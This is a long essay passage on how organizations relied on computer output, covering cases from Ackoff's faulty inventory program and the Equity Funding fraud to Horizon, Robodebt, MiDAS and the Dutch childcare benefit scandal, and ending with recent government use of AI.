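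The insurers' results fit this explanation too. Their head offices already controlled most decisions, so Leavitt and Whisler's theory and reinforcement politics both predict that computers would centralize them further. The two theories make different predictions only for organizations that were not already centralized, and the evidence from the cities favors reinforcement politics. But the city study relied heavily on what officials said about their own influence, which they had reasons to exaggerate or play down.

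In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen argued that researchers had been treating information technology and communication technology as one. Suppose a machine breaks down and a plant manager must choose which customer's order to delay. If a computer shows the manager the stock, the orders and the costs, the manager can choose without help. If a network makes it easy to ask headquarters, the manager is more likely to ask. Easier access to information should therefore move decisions down to plant managers, while easier communication should move them up to headquarters.

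They had data on about a thousand manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe. For plant managers, they measured how much each could invest without approval and how much say each had over hiring, new products and sales. For workers, they measured control over the pace of work and the division of tasks. Plants with enterprise resource planning, software that brings a firm's stock, orders and accounts together, gave their managers more autonomy. Those with computer-aided design and manufacturing gave workers more. Those with internal data networks gave both groups less.

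Firms choose their own software, so a firm that trusted its plant managers might have bought them better systems. Bloom and his colleagues therefore used differences that firms did not choose, such as their distance from the German headquarters of SAP, the leading maker of planning software, and telecommunications costs that varied with national regulation. The results became stronger, but they still depend on the assumption that distance from SAP affected autonomy only through the software.

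The federal field offices of the nineteenth century seem to contradict this, because Washington appointed more local managers as they became easier to reach. But Washington's problem had been trusting its managers, whereas the theory that Bloom and his colleagues tested assumes that local managers are honest and lack only knowledge. Easier communication can help headquarters both answer questions and catch thieves, so its effect on local authority depends on which of these headquarters had struggled to do.

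### An inventory program nobody checked

These studies measured who made decisions, not whether the people in charge understood the systems that informed them. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that managers often did not understand their systems. He thought designers wrongly assumed that a manager needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked.

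Ackoff's main example was a division of a medium-sized company that had bought about $2 million of equipment to control its production and inventory. A year later the division asked for new equipment costing several times as much. The chairman of the board admitted that he could not judge the request and asked Ackoff to look at it.

The system set a maximum stock level and a lower reorder point for each part, and the computer was supposed to order more when stock fell to the reorder point. Ackoff asked whether many parts had been above their maximum when the division installed the system, and many had. He then asked for a list of about thirty of them, some graph paper and the old daily reports, and began plotting the stock of the first part by hand.

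The graph showed that the computer had reordered the part when its stock fell to the maximum. The designer said that Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors. But as Ackoff kept plotting, the stock never fell much below the maximum, because the program treated the maximum as the reorder point. It made the same mistake for more than half the parts on the list.

Suppose a part has a maximum stock of 1,000 units and a reorder point of 200, and new stock arrives as soon as the computer orders it. Under the correct rule, stock falls from 1,000 to 200 before it is refilled, so it averages 600. Under the faulty rule, it stays near 1,000, so the company pays to keep about two-thirds more than it should. Production never runs out of the part, so nobody there has a reason to complain.

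Ackoff also asked about parts that workers used only in pairs, such as matching nuts and bolts. For more than half the pairs, the previous day's records showed very different numbers withdrawn, and nobody could explain why. This problem was separate from the reorder rule, since even a correct rule would produce wrong orders if the counts were bad.

By the end of the day he estimated that the computer was costing the company almost $150,000 a month more than the manual system it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. At that rate, a year's losses would nearly equal the price of the equipment. He advised the company to redesign the system and not to buy the new machines yet.

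A programming error caused the overstocking, but it lasted because the managers failed to check. The computer's daily reports contained the evidence. Ackoff thought the managers would never have let a manual system get so far out of control, and that they hadn't asked obvious questions because they felt incompetent to do so. The chairman was in a worse position to check, because he had only the division's own justification until he brought in an outsider.

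Ackoff does not name the company, and his figure came from rough calculations. He concluded that no company should install such a system until its managers can evaluate it, which may also be too much to expect of managers who use dozens of programs. But he needed no knowledge of programming to track a few parts over time and compare two counts that should have matched.

Ackoff had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulating among managers' desks, and he believed that most managers suffered more from irrelevant information than from a lack of relevant information. Chris Argyris (1982), who studied how organizations learn, recalled a company whose top managers hoped that a new financial information system would reduce destructive rivalry. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden in the system, and the managers admitted that it had made the rivalry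 more difficult to deal with.

### Equity Funding's invented policyholders

Nobody in Ackoff's case was trying to hide the error, but senior managers at Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles financial company, used the computer to deceive auditors, regulators and other insurers.

Equity Funding sold a package in which a customer bought shares in a mutual fund, borrowed against them, and used the loan to pay for life insurance. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), employees were recording fictitious loans as early as 1964. From 1969 they also recorded life insurance policies that nobody had bought. At the end of 1972 the company's life insurance subsidiary claimed $3.2 billion of insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious.

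The subsidiary raised cash by inventing policies and selling them to other insurers through reinsurance, a normal practice. On a genuine policy with a yearly premium of $300, a reinsurer typically paid 180 percent of the first premium. The subsidiary kept that first premium, so it received a net $240 in cash. In later years it had to pass on 90 percent of the customer's premium, or $270. When the customer didn't exist, the subsidiary had to find the $270 itself, most easily by inventing more than one new policy. Robertson (1973), in *Those daring young con men of equity funding*, reports an accountant's estimate that if the company began with fake policies worth $1 million in premiums, it would have to invent $250 million of insurance by the fifth year.

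The auditors' tests assumed that documents from different sources would be independent of one another. The managers broke that assumption in several ways:

- **Loans.** The auditors asked for a list of the loans. The company had about 20,000 customer programs and claimed 50,000, so employees had the computer print the real ones repeatedly. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each account number, which made the repetitions harder to notice.
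- **Borrowers.** The auditors chose 2,000 accounts to confirm by letter. Somebody ran the sample through the computer to find the duplicates and substituted other names and addresses, some of them belonging to friends.
- **Policies.** When an auditor asked for the file on an invented policy, employees forged one.
- **Bonds.** The company claimed to have $24 million of bonds at a Chicago bank. Managers rented an office there under a name close to the bank's, so that they could receive the auditors' inquiry and answer it.

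The auditors nearly ruined the last scheme by forgetting to mail the letter. The managers waited for days, afraid that the post office had delivered it to the real bank.

No auditor wrote to the supposed policyholders. Auditors did not normally do this, since an insurer usually has no reason to exaggerate how many policies it must pay out on, and Fred Levin, the company's second-in-command, forbade it, saying it would upset the salesmen. In 1971, accountants working for one reinsurer found missing files or other problems in more than a fifth of their sample. They wrote to 66 salesmen instead of the policyholders, and 49 confirmed the policies. When the accountants came back later that year, company officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and did not return.

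Robertson thinks that at least two dozen lower-ranking employees came to suspect that something was badly wrong. The computer listed the invented business under "Department 99", and some of the data-processing staff knew that the company never billed that department's customers.

Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the subsidiary, spoke out after the company fired him. On March 7, 1973, he told the New York insurance department and Raymond Dirks, a stock analyst who followed insurers. Two days later a California insurance official passed a vague version of his account to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The SEC suspended trading in the company's shares on March 28, after a newspaper reporter had brought it a fuller account and its staff had questioned Dirks and two former employees. Garrett (1973), the SEC's chairman, defended the agency's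 speed in *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr*, but acknowledged that it had heard suggestions of overstated assets in 1971. The agency had dropped the matter when three former employees denied any irregularity.

When California seized the insurance subsidiary on March 30, inspectors had still not found any fake policies. That afternoon, Illinois examiners learned that the bonds had never been in the Chicago bank. The company's auditors telephoned 35 supposed policyholders from suspicious parts of the business, and only six said they had the policies. The company filed for bankruptcy on April 5.

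The accountants' institute called this a "computer-assisted fraud". Managers made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce the supporting detail. In 1972 they used it to rebuild the subsidiary's records for the whole year so that the invented policies appeared to have been added gradually. The committee concluded that ordinary auditing, properly done, would probably have exposed the fraud, and that auditors needed no new computer techniques. The committee had an interest in finding the profession's rules sound, but the facts largely support its conclusion. A list with full account numbers would have shown the repetitions, and in 1975 a jury convicted three of the company's accountants.

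The people in charge were therefore the cause of the fraud, and it lasted so long because auditing was weak. The computer still mattered, because a forger working by hand would have needed many clerks, any of whom might have talked. By 1973 a few people could do most of that work. But there were still witnesses, and people who had worked inside the company exposed it.

### Supplemental Security Income, 1974

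On January 1, 1974, the federal government replaced the states' aid programs for poor people who were old, blind or disabled with a single program, Supplemental Security Income (SSI). Congress gave it to the Social Security Administration, which had earned a reputation for accuracy with its records of workers' wages. For SSI, the agency also had to know each person's current income, savings and living arrangements, any of which could change in a month. Someone with one dollar too much in savings could lose the whole payment, and someone who lived in another person's household and received support there lost a third of it.

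The program began badly. The Social Security Administration had to combine about 3 million records from some 1,350 state and local offices, according to *Problems Administering Supplemental Security Income For The Aged, Blind, And Disabled* (1976), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only half of those offices had computerized systems, and some of the records were wrong or incomplete. The agency had 14 months to build its own system, and its officials said they needed at least twice that. Programmers had to guess at unsettled rules, and two further changes by Congress became law the day before payments began.

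The agency had also badly underestimated the work. It designed a network to answer an average of 20,000 inquiries a day from field offices but received 50,000, with peaks of 100,000. It first estimated that rechecking each person transferred from the states would take 26 minutes, and later raised the estimate to 154. Overtime in local offices rose from 1.2 million hours to 4.9 million in a year, and applicants waited in crowded reception areas.

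The agency reviewed 23,013 cases from July through December 1974, when the full federal payment for one person was about $146 a month. Nearly a quarter had a payment error:

| Type of error | Share of cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Paid too much | 13.3% | $53.60 |
| Paid too little | 5.4% | $41.99 |
| Paid although ineligible | 6.1% | $101.25 |
| All payment errors | 24.8% | |

More than half of the mistakes behind these and other faulty cases concerned a person's income, and another 19 percent living arrangements. Reviews of the state programs two years earlier had found about the same percentage of errors. Officials pointed out that most of the sampled cases had come from the states, so the states were probably the source of many of the errors too. A national computer system had not made the payments more accurate, but this comparison doesn't show that it made them less accurate.

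The true error rate was probably higher than the agency reported. GAO rechecked 556 of the reviewed cases for its *Supplemental Security Income Quality Assurance System* (1978) and found errors in 3.4 percent more of them than the agency's reviewers had. The agency had also left some kinds of cases and errors out of its statistics.

GAO staff then tested the computer system itself, entering almost 5,000 test transactions from 28 offices during normal operation between April 1977 and September 1978. GAO's *Flaws in Controls Over the Supplemental Security Income Computerized System Cause Millions* (1979) reported that the system accepted some inaccurate data and that local employees could override many of its checks. The system also failed to exchange complete information with the agency's own pension system, so a person's SSI payment might not take account of their pension. In some cases the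 programs could not calculate a payment, so an employee worked it out by hand and forced the computer to pay it, which bypassed the checks.

From a sample of 39,075 records, GAO estimated that these weaknesses had caused more than $25 million in wrong payments. By the end of 1976, recipients had been overpaid more than $1.4 billion. The two figures cover different periods and GAO's estimate was not a complete count, but the gap suggests that faulty controls caused only a small part of the overpayments. An earlier GAO review, *Supplemental Security Income Payment Errors Can Be Reduced* (1976), identified the lack of accurate income information from other federal agencies as a principal cause. Better data from two of them, the Veterans Administration and the Railroad Retirement Board, would have cut overpayments by $60 million a year.

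GAO wanted the agency to let only supervisors override the computer's checks. This would have made unauthorized changes harder, but employees also needed overrides to help people whose cases the programs could not handle. In an office with long lines and too few supervisors, a stricter rule could have left eligible people waiting for approval without money. GAO also recommended that the agency remove, where it could, the limitations that made manual payments necessary.

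The organization around the machine, including Congress, best explains the failure of 1974. Senate Finance Committee staff reached much the same view in *The Supplemental Security Income Program* (1977), which described "near total administrative breakdown" in the early months and blamed mainly poor planning and inadequate resources. The planners were partly responsible because they gave Congress too little warning. In June 1973 the cabinet secretary in charge had assured senators that preparations were extensive and thorough. A decade later, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) thought the agency's leadership had changed too often in the 1970s, but found at least as strong a case against its long-serving managers, whom it considered insular and defensive.

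Some of the difficulty comes from the program's rules. In fiscal 2025 the government estimated the program's payment accuracy at 88.4 percent, according to its page *Supplemental Security Income (SSI)*. That figure measures dollars, so it can't be compared with the share of faulty cases in 1974, but it shows that errors remained common long after the agency replaced its first system.

Overpaid recipients could have to repay the money. By September 1975 the agency had identified $424.6 million in overpayments and recovered $28.5 million. It could waive a debt if the recipient had not caused the error and repayment would be unfair, and it had waived $39.7 million. It had not yet decided what to do about 1.2 million people who had received most of the rest. The states were better protected, because the agency had agreed to accept liability for errors above a set rate when it paid out state money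 on their behalf.

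## Automated findings of debt and fraud, 1999–2026

People whom the Social Security Administration overpaid in the 1970s might have to return the money, but the agency mostly attributed their debts to mistakes. Public bodies in Britain, Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands later went further, treating a computer's output as proof that people owed money, and often that they had stolen or cheated, and leaving the accused to show otherwise.

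### A shortage on the screen

In 1999 the government-owned British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who were self-employed and worked under contract, ran most branches, often inside a shop. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted the cash and stock, and if the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference.

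In his December 2019 judgment on Horizon's reliability, the High Court judge Peter Fraser described how a shortage could appear with no cash missing. In October 2015 a clerk at Dalmellington in Scotland was recording £8,000 that she had moved to a mobile branch. The screen stuck, so she kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times. Its records now showed £32,000 where there was £8,000, so it reported a shortage of £24,000. Fujitsu found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches.

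The Dalmellington clerk could see that the screen had stuck. Other faults left no sign in the branch, and a shortage looked the same whether it came from theft, a miscount or a software fault. Horizon gave sub-postmasters no way to record that they disputed a figure. To start the next accounting period, they had to pay the shortfall or accept it as a debt. Some instead entered cash they did not have so that they could open in the morning, which was false accounting.

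Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, called the Post Office helpline to report a shortage of about £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office charged her with theft, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. It dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed, among other terms, to repay the money and not blame Horizon. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it investigated the losses it claimed and decided whom to charge.

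The Post Office interpreted its contract to make sub-postmasters liable for every shortage, whatever the cause, until Fraser ruled in March 2019 that the contract did not. Like the Erie's Rule 6, that interpretation put the blame on the last person to use a system that others controlled.

Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else had a problem, and learned otherwise only by finding one another. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009, and 555 of them eventually sued together. By then about 1,000 people had faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*.

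### The presumption that the computer was right

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English prosecutors once had to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents of its document, before a court could admit a statement in that document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by wrong data being entered. Parliament repealed it, and the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 the criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had supported the change, according to Computer Weekly.

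In a Horizon case, the presumption worked like this:

1. The prosecutor produced Horizon's figures and did not have to prove that the software worked.
2. The defendant had to point to evidence that it might not have.
3. Only then did the prosecutor have to prove that it had.

Sub-postmasters usually couldn't get past the second step. According to Computer Weekly's article *The Data Bill*, people without access to a computer system are unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. Fujitsu kept the logs of known errors, and the Post Office decided what to disclose. When Seema Misra stood trial in October 2010 on a charge of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data, but the judge let the trial go ahead without it. The prosecutor argued that she would have noticed a fault in the computer if there had been one. The jury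 convicted her, and she was pregnant when she went to prison.

The presumption was only one cause, and may not have been the main one. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures against them. At Misra's trial, a Fujitsu engineer did give evidence for the system. Section 69 might not have saved her, because courts had come to accept thin proof under it. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew the tills could testify that they were working properly.

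In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate problems with its Horizon accounting system and to disclose what it knew about them. The judges held that by insisting Horizon was reliable, the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It treated a shortage in the accounts as a real loss and expected the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. The legal presumption that computers work correctly made this easier, because the Post Office did not have to show at the outset that its evidence was sound.

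British governments resisted reform for years, arguing that nearly every criminal case uses some computer evidence. Baroness Kidron replied that evidence so pervasive could hardly be allowed to stay "above the law" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on a narrower change. It would cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, but not things a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

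Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to legislate sooner. Her first amendment, in February 2026, would have made prosecutors show that any hardware and software they relied on were reliable. The redrafted version, which she moved on March 10 (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), would have abolished the presumption but still let in computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable only if there was a reasonable challenge. This largely met the objection about cost, because most defendants do not dispute the time on a text message.

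She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, offered to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance to prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters since he was their MP, accepted this but said it left an "absurdity" in place. He cited a letter from the minister showing that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols.

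The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and left the presumption unchanged. Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, had computer evidence on its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). The item concerned rules to encourage compliance with existing statutory conditions, which are weaker than section 69 was. The Criminal Justice Act 2003, for example, requires proof that a person fed accurate information into a machine, but does not change the presumption that the machine was properly set. Kidron had also asked how an accused person could make a case without access to the system, and better admissibility rules would not solve that problem unless they also required disclosure.

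### An income nobody earned

Horizon's faults were hard to find, but anyone who had changed jobs could have spotted those in Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, because they were in its method. The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments of welfare going back to 2010–11. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits office each fortnight with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, usually for the whole year.

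Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, for a total of A$26,000. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit from January to June, and truthfully reports no income.

1. The tax office's figure for the year is A$26,000.
2. The system divides it by 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each.
3. It compares this with the zero she reported in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, and so finds A$13,000 of income that she seems to have hidden.
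4. At the rates of late 2016, a single person received about A$529 a fortnight. The benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore cut it by A$75 + A$447.60 = A$522.60.
5. Over 13 fortnights the supposed debt comes to A$6,793.80, almost everything she received.

She owed nothing. Averaging is accurate only for people who earned about the same every fortnight, and people who need unemployment benefit for part of a year seldom do. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed government data for the later inquiry, found that between 20 and 40 percent of people on the two main benefits involved had earnings while receiving them, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Any of the others who had worked in another part of the year were in this worker's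 position.

Officials had used averaging before, but a compliance officer normally asked the employer for pay records first. Under Robodebt the recipient had to find the payslips, sometimes from five or more years earlier. If she did not reply or could not find them, the department used the averaged figure. Dropping the officer's inquiry let the department increase its reviews from roughly 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

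People complained, and many who appealed won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes numerous tribunal decisions that rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a level where a ruling would have drawn attention. Each decision therefore cancelled one debt but left the method in place. The method ended only after the government conceded a Federal Court test case in November 2019.

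By then the government had claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*) and collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency had made a similar mistake. Its new computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013, around the time the agency laid off about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared claimants' statements with employers' quarterly earnings reports. According to the claimants who later sued, it spread those earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the eight without work.

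An Australian in this position received a bill, but Michigan's system also decided whether the person had lied. It sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and allowed ten days for an answer. If no answer came, or if the answers matched certain patterns, it issued a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so a person accused of taking $2,000 owed $10,000, plus 12 percent interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds without going to court.

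Many people first learned they had been accused of fraud when the state took their money. Michigan's auditor general reported in 2016 that the agency did not answer most telephone calls. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016, which gave the state little reason to look for mistakes.

Legal aid lawyers and the autoworkers' union sued in April 2015, and the agency stopped the fully automatic findings that August. It then rechecked 22,427 of them and reversed 93 percent. It also rechecked 31,206 findings in which staff had taken some part, and reversed 44 percent. Altogether more than 34,000 findings of fraud were wrong.

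### All or nothing in the Netherlands

The Dutch system was the least automated of the four. The tax authority paid childcare benefit to parents in advance, covering up to nearly all of their childcare costs, and checked later that they had paid their own share. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who received a high-risk case got no explanation of the score.

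The officials' next step depended on how they read the law. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 in a year, the benefit covers €11,000, and the parent can prove that she paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate rule would reclaim the benefit on the unproven €200, about €183. In such cases the tax authority reclaimed all €11,000. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this practice until October 2019.

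The authority also stopped payments to whole groups at once, as in 2014, when it cut off some 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency. It labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The government later acknowledged that more than nine in ten of the labels it rechecked were unjustified. Parents lost homes and jobs, and courts placed some of their children in care. A lawyer for the families, two journalists and a few members of parliament brought the cases together between 2017 and 2019.

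The model selected which parents to check, and people made every harmful decision after that. Removing the model would have spared some parents, particularly foreigners, but officials would still have applied the same all-or-nothing rule to anyone they checked for another reason.

### Fraud and error before the computers

Defenders of these systems could fairly say that fraud and human error existed before automation. Some sub-postmasters stole before 1999. In 2013 Dutch television showed how gangs had collected benefits for Bulgarians who had spent almost no time in the Netherlands, and parliament demanded a crackdown. Australian officials had already averaged incomes by hand. The defenders' strongest point is that an error rate means little without something to compare it with.

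| System | People affected | Known error rate | Time until a court or the agency stopped relying on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | About 1,000 prosecuted; thousands more paid for shortages | None established | 20 years to the High Court's judgment |
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | Every debt that rested on averaging alone was unlawful; the share with a wrong amount is unknown | Over 4 years |
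| MiDAS | More than 34,000 wrongly accused | 93% when automatic, 44% with staff involved | Under 2 years |
| Dutch childcare benefit | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | Over 90% for the rechecked labels of intent or gross negligence | About 6 years from the start of risk scoring |

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, is best judged against the years before it. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives more than 900 reported convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with about 90 in the previous eleven years. Convictions rose from about eight a year to more than fifty, while the number of branches fell by roughly a third. Some of the rise may have come from a better accounting system catching more thieves, as the Post Office could argue. Nobody will ever know how many of the 900 were guilty, because Parliament quashed the convictions as a group in 2024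 without examining each one. But a sixfold rise in convictions among people the Post Office had itself vetted should have prompted somebody to check the new system before concluding that more of them were stealing.

The earlier figure is doubtful. In the 1990s some branches used Capture, a program run from floppy disks, which Lord Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 was also faulty. He put the number of disputed Capture convictions at fewer than 30, which would still be a substantial share of 90.

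Michigan offers the cleanest test, because one agency rechecked both kinds of decision by the same standard. Decisions with staff involvement had half the error rate of those made by computer alone, but they still wrongly accused 44 people in every 100, which is a terrible rate. The staff probably started from the same flags and the same spread-out earnings, and had little time to question them. Laws that now call for human oversight of AI assume that the person can do better than this. The two groups of cases may have differed in difficulty, and a reversal meant only that there was no fraud, not that the person had received the right amount.

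Robodebt is harder to judge, because some of the people it billed probably did owe something. In 2017 the department accepted that about one in five people who received a first letter owed nothing. Ministers said this showed the system was working, since those people had been able to explain. But the one-in-five figure is a poor measure of accuracy, because it counts only people who managed to answer and leaves out everyone who paid because they could not find a payslip from 2011.

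More reviews harm more people even when the error rate does not change. If 5 percent of reviews were wrong, 20,000 reviews a year would hurt 1,000 people, and 20,000 a week would hurt 52,000 a year. A clerk's mistakes also fall more or less at random, and some favor the claimant. Averaging always went wrong for the same sort of person and, for someone who had truthfully reported no income, could only add to the bill. A good supervisor reading a few dozen files would recognize a clerk's errors as carelessness. The errors from averaging should have been easier to see because the files would all look alike, but they looked like a pattern of cheating.

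### What staff and ministers knew

Fujitsu's engineers logged faults in Horizon from its first years. In the autumn of 2010, around the time of Misra's trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff met about a bug that had put the accounts of some 60 branches out of balance. According to their notes, which Fraser quoted, they discussed changing the branches' data and worried that the problem could affect court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon. Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts from its own offices, though the Post Office denied this for years.

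In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified for it at trials including Misra's had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office soon stopped this kind of prosecution, but the people already convicted did not learn of Clarke's advice until 2020. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in July 2025 that senior staff had maintained the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Ministers mostly repeated what the Post Office told them. They had chosen to keep the company at arm's length, so they had no source of their own.

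In 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at Australia's Department of Social Services advised that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left this out. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reports that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew of the advice and intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the proposal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and might have stopped the scheme, but Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled him too. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the method was unlawful, and Social Services left the draft unfinished.

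Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet, later became prime minister. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the papers no longer mentioned the legal difficulty. He rejected the finding. The commission also concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful, and Holmes remarked on how little interest anyone had shown in whether it was.

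In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that the authority had treated the 300 families wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. That December, in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry blamed parliament for passing a law that made no allowance for hardship, ministers for pressing for results against fraud, and judges for upholding the harshest reading of the law for years.

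In all three countries, someone inside the organization documented the problem at least two years before the practice ended or its victims found out. Weber expected officials to keep their knowledge from their masters, but these officials also kept it from one another. Ministers who might have asked about the problem had promised savings that depended on the practice being sound.

### Who answered for it

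Western Union printed on its forms that it would not pay for its operators' errors, but sub-postmasters paid for errors in Horizon that they could not see. Taxpayers later funded most of the compensation. By October 2025 the schemes had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. Fujitsu accepted in January 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute. The Inquiry heard that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a real possibility that 13 people had died by suicide.

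Police are investigating possible crimes at the Post Office. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, they were waiting for the Inquiry's final report before recommending charges. That report could not appear before September 2026. Any trial would concern events at least a decade old.

In Australia the government announced refunds in 2020 and settled a class action later that year. Newspapers put the settlement at A$1.2 billion, which included A$112 million in compensation. Nearly all of the total was money the government gave back or stopped demanding. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

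Holmes had referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate, as SBS reported, but reversed itself after its own inspector criticized how it had reached that decision. In March 2026 it published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. According to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions they had made to it were not admissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Officials are more likely to explain what happened if their answers can't be used to convict them, but this protection may mean that nobody is convicted. Congress made a similar trade-off in 1910, when it kept the railroad accident reports out of lawsuits.

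Michigan refunded about $21 million and moved the agency's director to another job. The state argued for years that claimants could not sue it for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that they could, and the state settled for $20 million that autumn, seven years after the case began.

The Dutch government was the only one to fall. Its junior finance minister resigned in December 2019 and the whole cabinet in January 2021, two months before an election that returned Mark Rutte as prime minister. The data protection authority fined the tax authority, another public body, €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful use of nationality data. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal case. Parents could claim at least €30,000 each, but many waited years for officials to work out what they had lost, partly because the files were incomplete.

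Some British cases are still undecided. In 2026 the Post Office chose to oppose the first Capture appeal, though the woman it had prosecuted was dead and her elderly husband was pursuing the case. The 2024 Act also left out prosecutions by the benefits department. With the Post Office's support, the department had charged about 100 sub-postmasters with benefit fraud. The department's reviews of those cases were running late in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

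## AI that prepares, makes and checks decisions, 2023–2026

A clerk could have repeated Robodebt's arithmetic on paper. Since 2023, institutions have adopted large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can read a case file, summarize it, draft a decision and criticize someone else's draft. Companies also run them as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching websites or changing files, without asking a person before each one. Overseers cannot check these systems by redoing the arithmetic, so they have to judge the results.

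### What federal agencies report

The United States publishes an unusually detailed list of its government's uses of AI. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They classed 445 of these as high-impact, a label that applies when the AI is the main basis for a significant decision or when its use affects people's rights or safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

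The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses, including software that summarizes clinical records and a voice bot for its call centers. It is also developing a program to predict whether a veteran is likely to attempt suicide. A doctor who reads only the summary of a patient's records still makes the decision, but depends on what the summary includes, much as a factory owner once depended on the foreman's slips.

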